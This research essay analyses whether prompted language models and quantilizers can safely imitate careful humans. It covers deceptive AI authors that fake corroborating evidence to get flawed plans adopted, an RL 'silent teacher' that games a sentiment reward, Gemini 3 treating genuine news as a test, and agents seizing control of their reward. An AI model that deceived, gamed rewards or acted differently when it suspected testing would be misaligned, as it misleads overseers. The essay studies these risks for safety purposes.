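Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this for commercial reasons, since a model that only lengthens prompts is of little use. They doubt that disguising the prompt would work on a strong predictor, because some things, such as the prime factors of a large number, are much easier to check than to fake. They put more hope in a model that represents the text as a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the report were genuine. They leave open whether training produces that behavior.

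### Fiction and the 9000 IQ

A title such as "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be a serious prompt, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would also suit an April Fools' post. Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* explains why adding praise to a prompt can make fiction a more likely continuation.

People often begin a prompt by describing a character with the traits they want. Nardo's first character, Alice, is smart, honest and helpful and has an encyclopedia at hand. Her answers tend to be better than the answers to a bare question, because characters described this way on the internet are more often right. The second character, Jane, has an IQ of 9000, a computer with unlimited power, and perfect honesty. No truthful text describes such a person, so the author is probably writing fiction, and a lot of the fiction on the internet is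 bad. Geniuses in bad fiction speak a dozen languages and win at chess, but they also make stupid mistakes when the plot requires it.

In Nardo's account, Alice and Jane are each a mixture of a person who really is smart and a fictional genius, with more of the fictional genius in Jane. Jane is therefore more likely than Alice to invent a gadget in the story, but less likely to recite a working blueprint. Praise helps only to the extent that characters who receive that particular praise give better answers in real text.

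Nardo argues that adding a sentence that says the description is true does not repair the prompt. The example given is a sentence saying that the story is "super-duper definitely 100% true". Nardo borrows a phrase from the philosopher Jacques Derrida, often translated as "there is no outside-text". Readers can treat a preface as part of the fiction, even though it seems to stand outside the book and certify its contents. Similarly, a sentence that certifies the rest of a prompt is just more text by an unknown author. If the rest is absurd enough, that sentence is probably false too.

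By Bayes' rule, a sentence in a prompt makes a reliable author more probable only if reliable authors write it more often than unreliable ones do. Accurate manuals rarely include a claim that they are accurate, whereas ghost stories and hoaxes often begin with a claim that everything in them happened. Adding a claim of accuracy to a prompt might therefore make a reliable author less probable.

By this argument, a sentence in the prompt can't guarantee a better result, but it can still make one more likely. Andreas's professor prompt raised the share of truthful answers by about 20 percentage points, even though it proved nothing about the professor. Nardo gives no measurements of Alice and Jane, and experiments with expert prompts are needed to find out how much praise is too much.

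### Sources that are not human

The chance that an impressive document has a non-human author depends on its date, so the same prompt can predict a brilliant person at one date and a machine at a later one. Hubinger and colleagues compare a prompt about an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 with the same prompt in 2022. The 1990 game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, while a strong enough game in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. A similar shift began in mathematics in 2026, as AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

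An AI author might be harmless, and a chess program certainly is, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about an AI that publishes persuasive, subtly flawed work because it expects people to find and use it. The predictor could imitate such an AI even if the training text contains no examples of its work. It only has to assign some probability to such an AI existing, as many well-informed people do, and raise that probability when a document is impressive.

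Hubinger still held a version of this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which applies it to reinforcement learning. Even a weak model can try to imitate a superintelligent AI, but it does so badly, and training that rewards good results selects against the imitation. As the model improves, the imitation gets better results, and the same training begins to favor it. In the same essay, Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone at 1–5%, down from 5–10%, because models with purely predictive training have stayed predictors as they have grown. That evidence concerns whether the model itself has goals, and a model that only predicts can still predict a badly behaved author.

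A reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* worried that little of a strange future's probability comes from the past we roughly know. More of it may come from other pasts, including ones in which a deceptive AI had already taken over. Another commenter asked why a takeover would be a more likely cause than people happening to do something odd. The answer depends on the relative probabilities of the two explanations.

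### When evidence against fiction makes things worse

In this invented example, a predictor considers only three sources for a document that reports an extraordinary result. The last column adds evidence that makes fiction a thousand times less likely to have produced the whole prompt, but doesn't change that likelihood for the other two sources.

| Source | Share before any prompt | Chance of producing the result | Share after the prompt | Share after the further evidence |
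|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able person | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Fiction | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% |
| Non-human or deceptive source | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 9% | 91% |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives weights of 0.9, 99 and 10 per million, and dividing each by their total of about 110 gives the fourth column. The able person's probability falls from nine tenths to less than a hundredth. Fiction now has most of the probability, which is a nuisance but usually easy to notice.

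The further evidence cuts fiction's weight from 99 to about 0.1. Most of that weight moves to the worst source, although the evidence seems to help because the able person's share rises tenfold. The odds between these two remain about 11 to 1 in favor of the worst source, because evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A user who keeps improving the prompt until the outputs stop sounding like a story could easily produce this result without noticing.

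A quantilizer with this base distribution would draw about nine plans in ten from the non-human or deceptive source, and no choice of q would fix that. The earlier bound on conditioning doesn't help either, because it allows the probability of any source to rise by a factor of up to one over the probability of the observation. Here the observation has a probability of about one in 9,000, so the bound would allow a source that starts at one in 1,000 to rise to certainty.

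This conclusion depends on the prior, though. If the deceptive source had a prior share of one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the same evidence against fiction would leave the able person with 89% and the deceptive source with 1%. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real model.

Hubinger and colleagues soften this argument somewhat in a footnote. A model given unusually good research dated to the present might treat the prompt as coming from a world where the whole field is further ahead, which would make the result less extraordinary. Suppose one possible world in 1,000 is like this, and an able person there produces the result one time in 100. Including these worlds raises the able person's overall chance of producing it from one in a million to about 11 in a million. After accounting for the evidence against fiction, the able person's share of the probability is about half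 instead of 8%. The explanation therefore doesn't have to be as strange, but how much this helps depends on how much probability the model gives to the field being further ahead.

### How improbable a condition can safely be

The example has a general form, which Hubinger and colleagues call a floor. Suppose the predictor gives some probability to a source that can fake anything a user might condition on. Such a source produces the evidence with a probability close to 1, however extraordinary the evidence is. Lucassen and Hubinger (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, write the consequence in odds. If the condition has probability x in a world without the faker, then

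odds of a faker after conditioning = odds of a faker before × 1/x

If the odds of a faker start at 1 to 1,000, a condition with a 1 in 10 chance of holding raises the probability of a faker to about 1%. A 1 in 1,000 condition raises it to 50%, and a 1 in a million condition raises it to 99.9%. A condition is therefore unsafe once it is less probable than the probability the predictor assigns to a capable faker already existing. Adding conditions about the future can't lower that probability, because the faker could have arranged for them to hold too.

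What matters is the predictor's own credence that an AI wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues think this could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor this good, if only because of uncertainty about what other laboratories have built. The model's estimate of the condition may also differ from the user's. A user might think a major war is fairly likely, while the model's knowledge of international politics leads it to assign the war almost no probability. The user would then unknowingly set a condition that the model finds less likely than AI authorship.

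Lucassen and Hubinger use the floor to decide when not to use the method at all. Suppose the odds of a faker are 1 to 1,000 and another plan has a 20% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4. Conditioning on an event with a probability of 1 in 4,000 would leave only a 20% chance that the output is genuine. Even if every genuine output were a complete success, this would do no better than the other plan, and conditioning on anything less probable would do worse. They don't recommend going near this limit, since that would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

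This assumes that the faker can match any condition. Hubinger and colleagues note that the floor drops if it can't. In the invented example, the faker produced the result only one time in 100, which lowers the floor from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. That is still higher than the able person's chance of one in a million.

Commenting on *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn noticed how heavily the argument depends on the assumption and suggested a way around it. If a user picks at random from 10 equally good conditions, the faker has to guess which one and will be right at most one time in 10. There might even be 1,000 weather patterns that would each push a predicted country's politics in a useful direction.

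Lucassen replied with an example of four events that can't happen together, each with a probability of 1/8 and each equally useful. If the user picks one at random, the faker matches it a quarter of the time, so the evidence doubles the odds of a faker. Conditioning on one of the four happening, without specifying which, has a probability of 1/2 and also doubles the odds. Randomizing therefore gains nothing over asking for something less specific. Jermyn agreed and concluded that one should use the least specific condition that serves the purpose. Lucassen still wanted a proof before giving up on randomizing, since more complicated cases might behave differently.

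The assumption about motive seems weaker to me than the one about ability, and neither reply deals with it. A faker of this kind has to expect that people will run predictors on documents like this one, and has to care about the result. That is at least conceivable for research that would decide how future AI systems behave, but it is hard to see why anything would fake the maintenance plan for a pump.

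Fiction has its own, higher floor. In the invented example, any result that able people produce less often than about one time in 9,000 is more likely to be fictional than real. Suitable evidence can lower this floor, unlike the other one, because novelists don't try to match a particular user's evidence.

### Corroborating evidence

To make fiction and parody less likely, Hubinger and colleagues propose conditioning on more observations. The textbook might appear on several days, none of them April 1, alongside detailed reviews elsewhere, news reports from reliable outlets and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. Attaching dates and web addresses to the training text would also help. They expect enough such evidence to make fiction a minor problem, which seems right if each item would be hard for a hoaxer to produce.

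The same evidence is much weaker at ruling out a source that can fake all of it, as the table showed. Even when faking isn't the concern, each surprising review or news report lowers the probability of the whole prompt, and every added document can contain a mistake that shows it was invented. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics, which a model might reasonably treat as a scene from an animated film.

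A model can explain away corroboration even when it is true, as Google's Gemini 3 did in two cases. Its training data ended in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it offline in 2025, and it accused him of trickery when told the date. It accepted the date once it could look things up. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another user asked it to edit a factual text about recent events. Its reasoning treated the text as fiction, partly because the date was after its training data ended and partly because it did not recognize GPT-5 as a real model.

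Access to search didn't always help. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 who leads the US Department of War. It found accurate news reports but, in its reasoning, described them as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. Gemini still gave a reasonable answer nearly every time.

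These are anecdotes about a post-trained assistant, and its later training may explain the behavior. One commenter suspected a side effect of training it to resist manipulative inputs. But the reports were genuine and several sources agreed, and the model still reasoned that the agreement was part of the test. A prompt-writer who invents a set of news reports would give a predictor much weaker evidence.

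### Short horizons, slower progress and parallel runs

Hubinger and colleagues also consider ways to make a non-human source less likely from the start, such as asking only about the near future. If a user requests 1,000 years of research history, an AI may well take over somewhere along the way, whereas 10 years leave less time for that. But a complete solution to a hard problem is much less likely within a year than within a century, so a short horizon makes a non-human source a more plausible explanation for such a result. Short horizons may therefore backfire for ambitious requests, though they work for modest ones.

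Conditioning on slower AI progress is meant to keep the long horizon. The prompt might report a natural disaster that destroyed chip factories, a collapse in international supply chains, a catastrophic solar flare, or even a nuclear war that some researchers survived. The event only needs to be fairly probable according to the predictor and bad for AI development. If a disaster has one chance in 50 and the desired research then has one in 200, the combined condition has one chance in 10,000, which the user has to compare with the floor. The disaster makes a future AI less likely but doesn't remove one that already exists. Training a predictor only on older text would move the starting point for its predictions back in time, but it would leave less training data and requires changing the model rather than the prompt.

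A user who gets one year of useful research from the model might paste it into a new prompt as if it already existed, ask for another year, and repeat. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each round adds a condition with one chance in 20, a chain of five rounds has one chance in 3.2 million. Running five separate prompts in parallel on different parts of the problem avoids this compounding, because each prompt has one chance in 20 and every run can stay above the floor.

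This works only if the problem divides into parts that don't need each other's results. Taking more samples can also raise the chance of getting a bad one. If each run independently has a 1% chance of coming from a deceptive source, 100 runs have about a 63% chance of including at least one such output. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the runs may not be independent from the user's point of view. If the model already assigns nearly all probability to one kind of source and only the user is uncertain which, the outputs will be all good or all bad, and extra runs add no risk. Lucassen and Hubinger add that a manipulative AI could hide its traces online to keep the model uncertain, which would make the runs more independent and raise the total risk. In either case, a quantilizer needs many draws, and selecting for a high score might favor a deceptive output.

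### Asking for less

Each of these remedies makes a condition less probable, which brings it closer to the floor. The remaining reply is to lower the probability by less. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as accepting that it isn't safe to ask a pretrained model for more than a human would probably produce.

Suppose the prompt in the invented example asks for a good result that an able person produces one time in 1,000, instead of one time in a million, and the other two rates stay the same. The shares after the prompt are then about 89% for the able person, 10% for fiction and 1% for the deceptive source. This is far better than any result from adding evidence, and it requires no invented news reports.

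A less ambitious prompt can produce equally good results, since a prompt can't supply an ability that the model lacks. If a model can do only graduate-level mathematics, prompting for the greatest mathematician in history makes strange authors more likely without improving the mathematics. Hubinger and colleagues recommend staying at the capability elicitation frontier, the highest level of ability that a model has and that a method can elicit. They suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring how well the model performs under each, and stopping where performance stops rising.

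This procedure is the part of their discussion that is easiest to try on a current model. However, a rise in performance shows only that the prompt drew out more ability, not whose work the model is predicting. In the chess example, a condition that moved the prediction from a strong human to a computer would improve the moves, so a user following the procedure would continue. Measuring performance gives the user a reason to stop when asking for more has no benefit, but the floor may be a reason to stop earlier. Someone who wants a careful human policy also needs a rough idea of how well careful humans do on the task, and should be suspicious of a prompt that does much better.

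Quantilization loses less from this than the original proposal did, because the score supplies the improvement. If one ordinary careful plan in 20 is good enough, the prompt doesn't have to mention excellence. But selecting the top-scoring twentieth of plans can make the novelist or the deceiver up to 20 times as likely, just as conditioning on a one-in-20 result can.

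## The case that selecting the best outputs undoes the human imitation

A quantilizer scores a plan by its contents, regardless of who wrote it. Drawing many plans and keeping the best therefore also gives plans the model wrote while imitating a novelist or a deceiver more chances to be chosen.

### More power, more danger

Jermyn, who proposed building a quantilizer from a prompted language model, also made the main argument against doing so. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that such a quantilizer has little advantage over the model it draws from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

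With q = 1, the system draws a single plan and uses it. If the prompt works, the plan is about as good as a random good person's. Such a person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, and so is a system that copies them. A user who wants more can describe the person in the prompt as extremely capable, which should bring the work near the top of the human range. Jermyn thinks even this is risky, since a very capable biologist might invent something valuable that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Any increase in human ability brings that risk, so Jermyn doesn't treat it as specific to AI.

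The user can also lower q. A large number of draws might include the same biologist on the best day of their life, which is what the user hopes for, but it might also include a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist. All three are improbable under the base distribution and could score very well, so lowering q can make the deceptive AI more likely as well as the biologist's best day.

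The gain is also small for the computation it takes. Drawing 1/q plans and keeping the best applies at most log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is 6.6 bits for 100 plans and 13.3 bits for 10,000. Each further bit requires twice as many draws. Jermyn expected that a developer would probably do better by using the computation to train a larger model for longer.

Taylor's original paper describes a variant called "targeted impact" meant to avoid the trade-off. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, since the variant seemed to lead to the same algorithm. Jermyn asked readers to explain it, but none of the commenters did.

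### How a small share grows

Let ε be the share of the prompted distribution that doesn't come from the careful human. It includes fiction, people who wrongly think they are careful, and any non-human source. A quantilizer can make any single output at most 1/q times as likely, so the same limit applies to all of these outputs together:

share of selected outputs not from the careful human ≤ ε / q

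With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the ceiling is 10%. Counting draws gives nearly the same answer: the chance that 100 independent draws contain at least one such output is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and if these outputs always score highest, the system will use one that often. If the user asks for more skill and the request raises ε to 0.01 by making strange authors more likely, the ceiling rises to 100% and the chance that 100 draws contain at least one rises to 63%.

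These figures are worst cases. The actual share depends on r, the chance that an output from the wrong kind of author scores in the top fraction q. After selection, the share is exactly ε × r / q. With q = 0.01, this gives:

| Chance that a wrong author's output reaches the top 1% | Share after selection if ε = 0.001 | Share after selection if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
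| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

In the 1% row, the wrong authors score no better than anyone else, so selection doesn't change their share. In the row above, they score badly and selection removes most of them. Scoring programs by running them against a set of tests would likewise remove most outputs from cranks and novelists. The objection therefore holds only if outputs from the wrong authors tend to score well. This is plausible when the score measures how good a plan looks. A novelist has no reason to include the delays and spare parts that make a real engineer's plan look worse, and a source that wants people to adopt its plan will write it to score well.

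It is hard to establish that ε is small enough. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.001, an inspector would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find nothing wrong. The inspector can catch a short story, but may well miss a plan that a deceptive source wrote to pass inspection.

The damage a wrong author can do matters as much as the share of outputs it writes. A 10% ceiling on that share might be tolerable if the worst output is a silly story, but not if the worst output could do a billion dollars of damage. One of Jermyn's readers pointed out that the guarantee disappears if the hidden damage an output can do has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that any useful limit exists.

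Ryan Carey, who ran the video-game experiments with quantilizers, thinks the guarantee is weak even before any outputs are scored. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) treats a language model as already a quantilizer over human text, whose q is the very low chance that a human would write the prompt. This view is too pessimistic for a plain prompt, which is improbable mostly because of its exact wording.

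### Replies to Jermyn

One commenter thought Jermyn had made the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that search for the highest score, not safer than a plain draw from the same model. They suit tasks where the base distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe.

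The arithmetic supports this. If ε is zero, then ε/q is zero for every q, and if ε is 0.01, even a mild quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a ceiling of 10%. The reply is also right about what quantilizers are for, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use a prompted language model as the base, because the prompt was supposed to make ε small.

The same commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid drawing 100 plans for every decision. This would save computation, but the second model would be another imitation with its own errors, and its training data would include any bad outputs that got through the filter.

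Sam Marks, who had recently published *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022), also replied. That post discusses the kind of model that Paster and colleagues tested, which learns from scored records of past attempts. Asking such a model for an attempt that scores as well as the top 5% of past attempts turns it into a quantilizer. Ordinary web text has no scores, so Jermyn's version needs many draws and a separate scoring function.

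In online generative modeling, the model's own attempts go back into its training data, so the typical score in the data rises over time. Marks suggested that one could keep requesting the work of a pretty good biologist, rather than the world's best, while the standard the model associates with "pretty good" rose. He didn't know whether this would be safer. Jermyn thought it might avoid a sudden switch from a human author to an AI, and preferred it to asking for superhuman work directly. But he found it quite plausible that a gradual path could also lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

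A rough calculation supports Jermyn's doubt. If each round keeps the top-scoring half of the outputs and the next model copies them perfectly, the share of outputs from wrong authors can double every round. Over ten rounds it can grow about a thousandfold, the same limit as for one quantilizer with q = 0.001.

Marks recognizes that, after enough rounds, deception or cheating on the score could become normal for the model. One suggested precaution is to draw a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human records. If 0.1% of outputs show such behavior at first and each round keeps the top half, this precaution would hold the figure to at most 0.6% after ten rounds, when it could otherwise reach 100%. It helps much less if each round keeps only the top tenth, because the figure could still grow about fivefold per round. Marks also hopes that bad behavior would appear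 slowly and hesitantly, giving people time to penalize the first attempts.

The post also connects these methods to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher reward. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, to keep the two close. The best policy under this penalty takes each action with a probability proportional to its base probability times an exponential function of its reward. Marks is more nervous about this than about a quantilizer, because a large enough reward can make an action likely however rare it was in the base model, whereas a quantilizer multiplies an action's base probability by at most 1/q.

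### What training on human text leaves open

So far, ε has referred to outputs that fit the prompt but come from the wrong author. A model may also be wrong about what the careful human would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the usual training does little to prevent the errors that matter most here.

Write H(a) for the probability that the human takes action a, and M(a) for the probability that the model gives it. Training a predictor on human behavior reduces

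KL(H || M) = Σ H(a) log(H(a) / M(a))

The training loss is an average over what the human does, so actions that the human never takes drop out of the sum. Suppose an engineer would never override a certain safety lock, and the model gives this action a probability of one in 1,000. This error adds only 0.001 nats to the loss, because it leaves slightly too little probability for the engineer's real actions. By comparison, a choice between two equally likely words adds 0.69 nats even when the model predicts perfectly.

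A quantilizer needs a limit on the opposite error, which is giving an action much more probability than the human does. If the model never makes any action more than C times as likely as the human does, then

Q(a) ≤ M(a) / q ≤ (C / q) × H(a)

and the original guarantee survives with C/q in place of 1/q. With C = 5 and q = 0.01, a harmful human mistake could become 500 times as likely instead of 100. In the example of the safety lock, there is no such C, because no multiple of zero reaches one in 1,000.

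Cohen and colleagues give a short proof of the same point about KL limits. If an agent copies the model exactly, its divergence from the model is zero. But even when the model's training error is arbitrarily small, the agent's divergence from the human can still be infinite, because the agent, like the model, sometimes does something the human never does.

Total variation distance, another common measure, is based on the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is a worse way to limit an agent than KL divergence. Under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected score, even when the base is a perfect copy of the human. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions the base would never take, as a quantilizer does.

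### Simple behavior in new situations

The paper's main theorem explains why even an ideal imitator would leave some probability on behavior that the human would never show. The ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every explanation of the human's past actions that a computer program could express. It halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit of program length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A separate agent then pursues a score, with a limit on how far its lifetime behavior may diverge from the imitator's.

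For every program that imitates the human, the proof constructs a double by adding an instruction to stop imitating once a certain event has happened and search instead for behavior that scores above some target. The event must be one that has never happened before, such as the first time that the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House. The program and its double make identical predictions up to that point, so no past data can favor one over the other.

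If the added instruction is Δ bits long, the double has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Across all explanations, doubles therefore contribute at least that fraction of the imitator's predictions after the event, so an agent that adopts the score-seeking behavior diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits. The instruction only has to describe the event, the score and a number that fixes the target, and include some general search code. Its length doesn't depend on how the human behaves, so the same bound applies even if the human would never seek the score.

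Suppose Δ were 20, which is probably far too low for a real search program. The doubles would have at least one part in a million of the weight, which an ordinary sample would hardly ever reveal. The agent could switch to near-optimal behavior using at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, of its allowance. It could also wait for the right moment, because imitating uses none of the allowance. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-optimal behavior is dangerous because they expect a capable agent to get the highest reward by taking control of the reward and stopping people from interfering.

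More data about the human hardly helps. It makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the bound changes only because the simplest events happen and are no longer new, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple new event ahead.

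An event like that may be so far ahead that no real agent would reach it, so the proof alone doesn't show that simple new events will be frequent within a system's lifetime. For that, the paper relies on the experience of self-driving car developers, who have enormous datasets and still find that their cars meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

The theorem is less worrying for a quantilizer that makes only one decision. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can diverge from its base by at most 6.6 bits. If the doubles had one millionth of the base's probability, selection could raise their share to at most about one in 10,000. But one in a million is the minimum in this example, and a real model might give some simple bad behavior a much higher probability. Over 100 separate decisions, the limit grows to 664 bits, which could be enough for a long program. Choosing whole plans avoids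 this growth, but the quantilizer then has to predict new situations before they arise.

### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the human imitation that the teacher had to stay close to. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded, and they trained it to maximize the total reward over a 256-token conversation.

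The usual fixed KL penalty did not work well. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others.

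The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a silent teacher and student can fit many empty replies into 256 tokens. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, when the base model did not yet expect the teacher to be silent. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A limit of 10 nats was not enough for that, but the agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

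The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of conversations. In every pairing, it usually preferred the teacher with less optimization:

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

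Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the budget halves the average divergence per token, but the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theory predicts that behavior will be simple because it is close to optimal, whereas silence is simple for other reasons and happens to earn a high reward from this classifier. Cohen and colleagues also say that the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. But they found that an agent can use a small budget to push a base model into simple behavior that people would not want.

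They infer, without having measured it, that the silent teacher is further from real teachers than from the model. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. That seems right about teachers, but the training text may also include broken transcripts and language worksheets with blank lines after each speaker's name. If the model was correctly predicting those documents, it was imitating the wrong kind of author, and imitating the training text better would not remove the silence.

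The budgets are also large for quantilization. A quantilizer's divergence is at most ln(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. Ten nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million. If the base model produced a silent conversation once in 22,000 draws, a batch of 100 draws would include one less than 0.5% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also searches differently. A quantilizer at q = 1/22,000 would need about 22,000 complete conversations for every choice, whereas a trained agent learns which early moves lead to high rewards and then makes them every time. The KL budget limits only the average divergence from the base model, so the agent can diverge far more in some places than in others. With 10 nats, it could take an action half the time even if the action's base probability were one in 2 billion, as long as it followed the base model otherwise. A quantilizer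 with the corresponding q could raise that probability only to about one in 90,000. The silent teacher is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning with a KL limit than about choosing the best of 100 plans.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its explanations of the human. The pessimistic imitator keeps the leading explanations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If the explanations differ in the probabilities they assign, these lowest values add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

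Suppose it has three equally probable explanations of an engineer:

| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Run a test | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Override the alarm | 0% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 10% |

If overriding the alarm scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will always override it when drawing from the ordinary average, but never when drawing from the pessimistic imitator, because one credible explanation rules out overriding.

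A parameter α determines how many explanations stay in the set. The imitator ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the explanations ranked above it. If α is small enough compared with the initial weight of the correct explanation, that explanation will, with high probability, always stay in the set. While it stays there, the pessimistic imitator never makes an action more likely than the human does. Any limit on an agent's divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the human, and a quantilizer's original 1/q bound holds again because C is at most 1.

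A developer could lose this protection by ignoring requests for help. If the system discards them and draws again until it gets an action, it scales up the probability of every action. That makes little difference when the system asks for help 10% of the time, but at 99% it makes each action up to 100 times as likely. To keep the protection, requests for help have to count among the 1/q draws.

Caution has drawbacks. In an extreme case, the explanations might have no action in common, and the imitator would always ask for help. According to earlier theory, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests must become rare in the long run, though someone has to be available to answer them. The authors also concede that keeping an agent close to human behavior may limit how far it can surpass people.

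The main obstacle is that nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator exactly, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues described finding a practical approximation as an open question. An obvious candidate is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important explanations. Several models trained on the same text might share the same mistake.

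Later work has made pessimism easier to train by applying it to the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that agents optimizing an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty that kept them near the base model, while agents optimizing a reward trained to be pessimistic did better without the penalty. A pessimistic score could help a quantilizer by making bad outputs less likely to reach the top fraction. But the paper measured how often an agent's outputs won against others, which is weak evidence about rare disasters, and without the penalty, only the score keeps the agent close to human behavior.

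The forum post *safety cases for pessimism* outlines a version for reinforcement learning in which an adversary learns a model of the world that has to fit past observations and rewards nearly as well as the best model does. *Announcing AIXI Labs* describes a new organization that aims to build prototypes of practical systems based on Cohen's theory and get leading AI companies to adopt them.

Even a practical pessimistic imitator would protect only against errors about what its demonstrators would do. An imitator whose demonstrators were careful engineers working on the task would be close to what quantilization needs. But if it learned from web text, the correct explanation of its data would describe everyone who writes on the web, including novelists, and the share ε would still depend on the prompt.

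## Does describing a careful person produce one, and for how long?

A quantilizer built on a prompted model is only as safe as the author the prompt brings out, so the first disagreement is over whether asking for a careful person produces one. The question is about character and caution, not skill. A prompt might determine what the author claims to be, how they write, or what they do. An engineer can call herself careful, write in a measured tone, and still leave a valve open. The quantilizer's bound applies to actions, so a careful self-description or tone matters only if careful actions come with it.

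### Saying and doing

Jermyn's "good person" prompt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also fits people who wrongly think they are good. Suppose 70% of the people who write plans for a certain job are careful, and careless people call themselves careful as often as careful people do. Adding the claim "I am careful" to the prompt then leaves the share of careful writers at 70%. If careless people make the claim more often, adding it lowers that share.

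*The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested assistants before and after giving them a persona with a particular trait. Models given a persona with strong self-regulation reported clearly more self-regulation on questionnaires. But the personas had little effect on behavior in tests of risk-taking and of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A model's questionnaire answers, but not its behavior, reliably showed whether it had been given a persona.

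Asking more specific questions helps only a little. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), models' answers to questions about a task only weakly matched their behavior on it, even in the same session, and the match disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate sessions. People show a similar gap. In a large human study that the paper cites, risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but risk-taking tasks agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. A gambling game may therefore be a poor measure of caution. These results don't rule out a prompt affecting an engineer's decision to run a test, but they suggest that a model's description of itself is poor evidence that the prompt has worked.

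The wording of the persona may matter. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) avoids trait labels and instead gives each agent an attitude to risk and a description of what it intends to do when a choice is risky. It cites findings that specific descriptions of behavior like these predict language models' actions better than broad traits do. A prompt for a careful engineer, for example, might say that the engineer stops and asks whenever a reading is missing. Such a prompt is close to a rule, though, and nobody can write a rule for every situation.

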